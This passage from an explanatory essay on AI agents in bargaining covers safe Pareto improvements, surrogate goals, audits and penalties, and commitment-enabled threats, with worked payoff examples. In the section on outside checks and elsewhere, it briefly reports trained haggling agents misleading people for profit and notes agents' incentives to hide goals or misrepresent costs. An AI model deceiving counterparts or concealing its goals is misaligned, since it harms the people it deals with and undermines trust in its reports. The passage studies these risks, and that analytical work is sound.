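Agents that follow all these rules may still fail to agree, so designers can also try to make failure less harmful. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) studies safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to agents' instructions that leave every party at least as well off as before, however the agents would have bargained.

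In one example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert, and each appoints a representative to decide whether to send an army to claim it. If both send armies, a devastating war follows. Suppose the countries instead tell their representatives to make any claim without sending an army, but to treat conflicting claims as if they meant war. The representatives face the same choice as before and should decide in the same way, but conflicting claims no longer do any damage. The countries don't need to predict who would have given way or agree on a fair division. Each makes its instructions depend on the other's, since otherwise one could send an army against an unarmed neighbour.

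The idea also works with the numbers in the table. Suppose A and B agree that if B refuses a demand, they will accept the result of a simulated war with the same even odds and no damage. If they bargain as before, A still demands 0.65 and B still refuses 37.5 percent of the time. A's average payoff rises from 0.556 to 0.594, and B's from 0.378 to 0.406.

But refusing no longer hurts B, so B would prefer to refuse any demand above 0.5. A would then get 0.5 on average, less than it expected without the agreement, so it would not sign. Oesterheld and Conitzer avoid this problem by binding the representatives to public instructions that fix how much each representative dislikes a clash. In their games, both sides know the payoffs. If only B knows its cost of fighting, B can understate that cost in the instructions, so it again has an incentive to misrepresent it.

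The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, discusses a related danger in its 2026 research agenda. Agents may make larger demands because they expect failure to do little harm, so others will refuse to take part. One remedy is for each agent to demand only what it would have demanded if the other had not taken part. To check this, the other side needs to know what the agent would have done in that hypothetical case. Agents may also disagree about which improvement to adopt.

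A safe Pareto improvement can also raise the agents' payoffs when they don't clash. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, give an example in which two agents each choose whether to stand firm or give way. If both stand firm, each loses 9. If only one does, it gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both give way, each gets 3. The second agent could also concede completely, but it never does because it would get nothing, while the first would get 8.

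The agents can use this neglected option by agreeing on side payments in advance. If only the first stands firm, the second concedes completely and the first pays it 3, leaving the first with 5 and the second with 3. If both stand firm, they hold a lottery that results in the original clash five times out of twelve and otherwise in the outcome of both giving way, for an average payoff of −2 each. Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so neither agent has a reason to choose differently than before. In randomly generated games, allowing such payments made safe Pareto improvements much more common.

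A surrogate goal applies the same idea to threats. The designer gives the agent a new goal that nobody really cares about, such as preventing the manufacture of platinum spheres, in the hope that anyone who threatens the agent will target that goal instead of the real one.

*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) gives an example in which the target of a threat loses 5 by giving in. If the target refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, the target loses 10 and the threatener loses 2. The target then adopts a surrogate goal, and the threatener would lose only 1.9 by attacking it. The threatener therefore does better to threaten the surrogate goal, and the target's agent gives in as often as before. But if the agent refuses, the attack does the target no real harm.

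Private information makes this harder because only the threatener knows its payoffs from attacking each goal, so the target may not know which one the threatener would rather attack. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models these payoffs as independent and normally distributed. If both goals are equally attractive on average, the surrogate deflects half of all threats. Making it one standard deviation more attractive raises this to 76 percent, and two standard deviations to 92 percent. But a threatener who loses less by carrying out a threat is also in a stronger bargaining position. The target's expected loss from this is 2.1 times as large at one standard deviation as when the goals are equally attractive, and 3.6 times as large at two.

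Threateners must also believe that the agent cares about platinum spheres. Baumann notes in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that people usually judge an agent's values by what it spends effort on, and an agent that spent much effort on its surrogate goal would neglect its real one. According to *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, an agent with a surrogate goal also has a strong incentive to keep it secret, since revealing it invites threats. The designer would therefore have to make the goal visible instead of relying on the agent to announce it.

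### Checks outside the agent

An ordinary program can easily catch some failures, such as accepting an offer that loses money. In the bargaining games of *Who Should Know What?*, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept a loss-making offer in 8.9 percent of negotiations when it was given only its own limit. In the trade that Liang and Xu studied, a seller whose goods cost $30 a unit loses money if it accepts less than $1,200 for 40 units. A program outside the language model can calculate this from the formal offer and block the deal. The program cannot determine whether the seller could have got $1,800, or whether anything the agents said was true.

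Paying agents by results is another outside check, but it is better at encouraging effort than honesty. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, describe a mine owner who cannot see how hard a worker digs. Paying the worker $100 only for a large find raises the owner's average profit from $1,000 to about $1,433. A bargaining agent rewarded only for profit may mislead people to earn it, as the trained hagglers did.

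Records and penalties address false claims directly. In the earlier example of cheap talk, a half-hearted B gained 0.2 by claiming to be determined. If an audit exposed this lie one time in four, a penalty of 0.8 would remove the gain. If the audit also wrongly found one honest agent in twenty to be lying, the penalty would have to rise to 1, and an honest agent would lose 0.05 on average by making a claim.

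This works only for claims that somebody can later check. Invoices can show what an item cost a seller, and a written copy of a rival's offer can show that the offer was made. It is much harder to prove that a buyer who walked away at $600 would have paid $700. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies safe Pareto improvements based on commitments that others can verify afterwards, and checking those commitments also depends on good records.

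The checks available depend on who controls the agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes between agents inside one organisation, agents in a shared environment with agreed rules, and agents on the open internet. A single company can record everything its own agents say. A marketplace can require records from all its members and impose penalties on them. No central authority can do either on the open internet, so an agent there should rely less on what others tell it.

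### When credible commitments encourage threats

Conditional disclosure and safe Pareto improvements both depend on agents being able to make binding commitments. Clifton warns that this ability could also encourage threats and so increase total harm, and unpublished modelling at the Center on Long-Term Risk supports this warning.

In one example of a threat, the target loses 5 if it gives in and 10 if it refuses and the threatener follows through. The target therefore refuses unless it thinks the chance of follow-through is above 50 percent. If better commitment devices raise that chance from 30 to 45 percent, the target still refuses, and its expected loss from each threat rises from 3 to 4.5. If the chance rises above 50 percent, the target gives in, which makes threats profitable and encourages more of them.

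*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* lists limits on commitment power among its directions for research. The law already sets such limits. Clifton notes that people can sign enforceable contracts but usually cannot ask to be locked up if they fail to carry out a threat. A marketplace for AI agents could likewise enforce promises to pay, deliver or keep a secret, but refuse to enforce promises to do harm.

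A commitment to reject anything below 60 percent of the gain is hard to classify, because it threatens nobody directly but prevents agreement if both agents make it. The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that this could happen even between AI systems that can inspect each other's commitments, if each locks in its demand before seeing the other's. Clifton suggests that agents could make such commitments conditional, so that incompatible demands lead to a second round of bargaining under different rules. But an agent that expects a second round has less reason to moderate its first demand.
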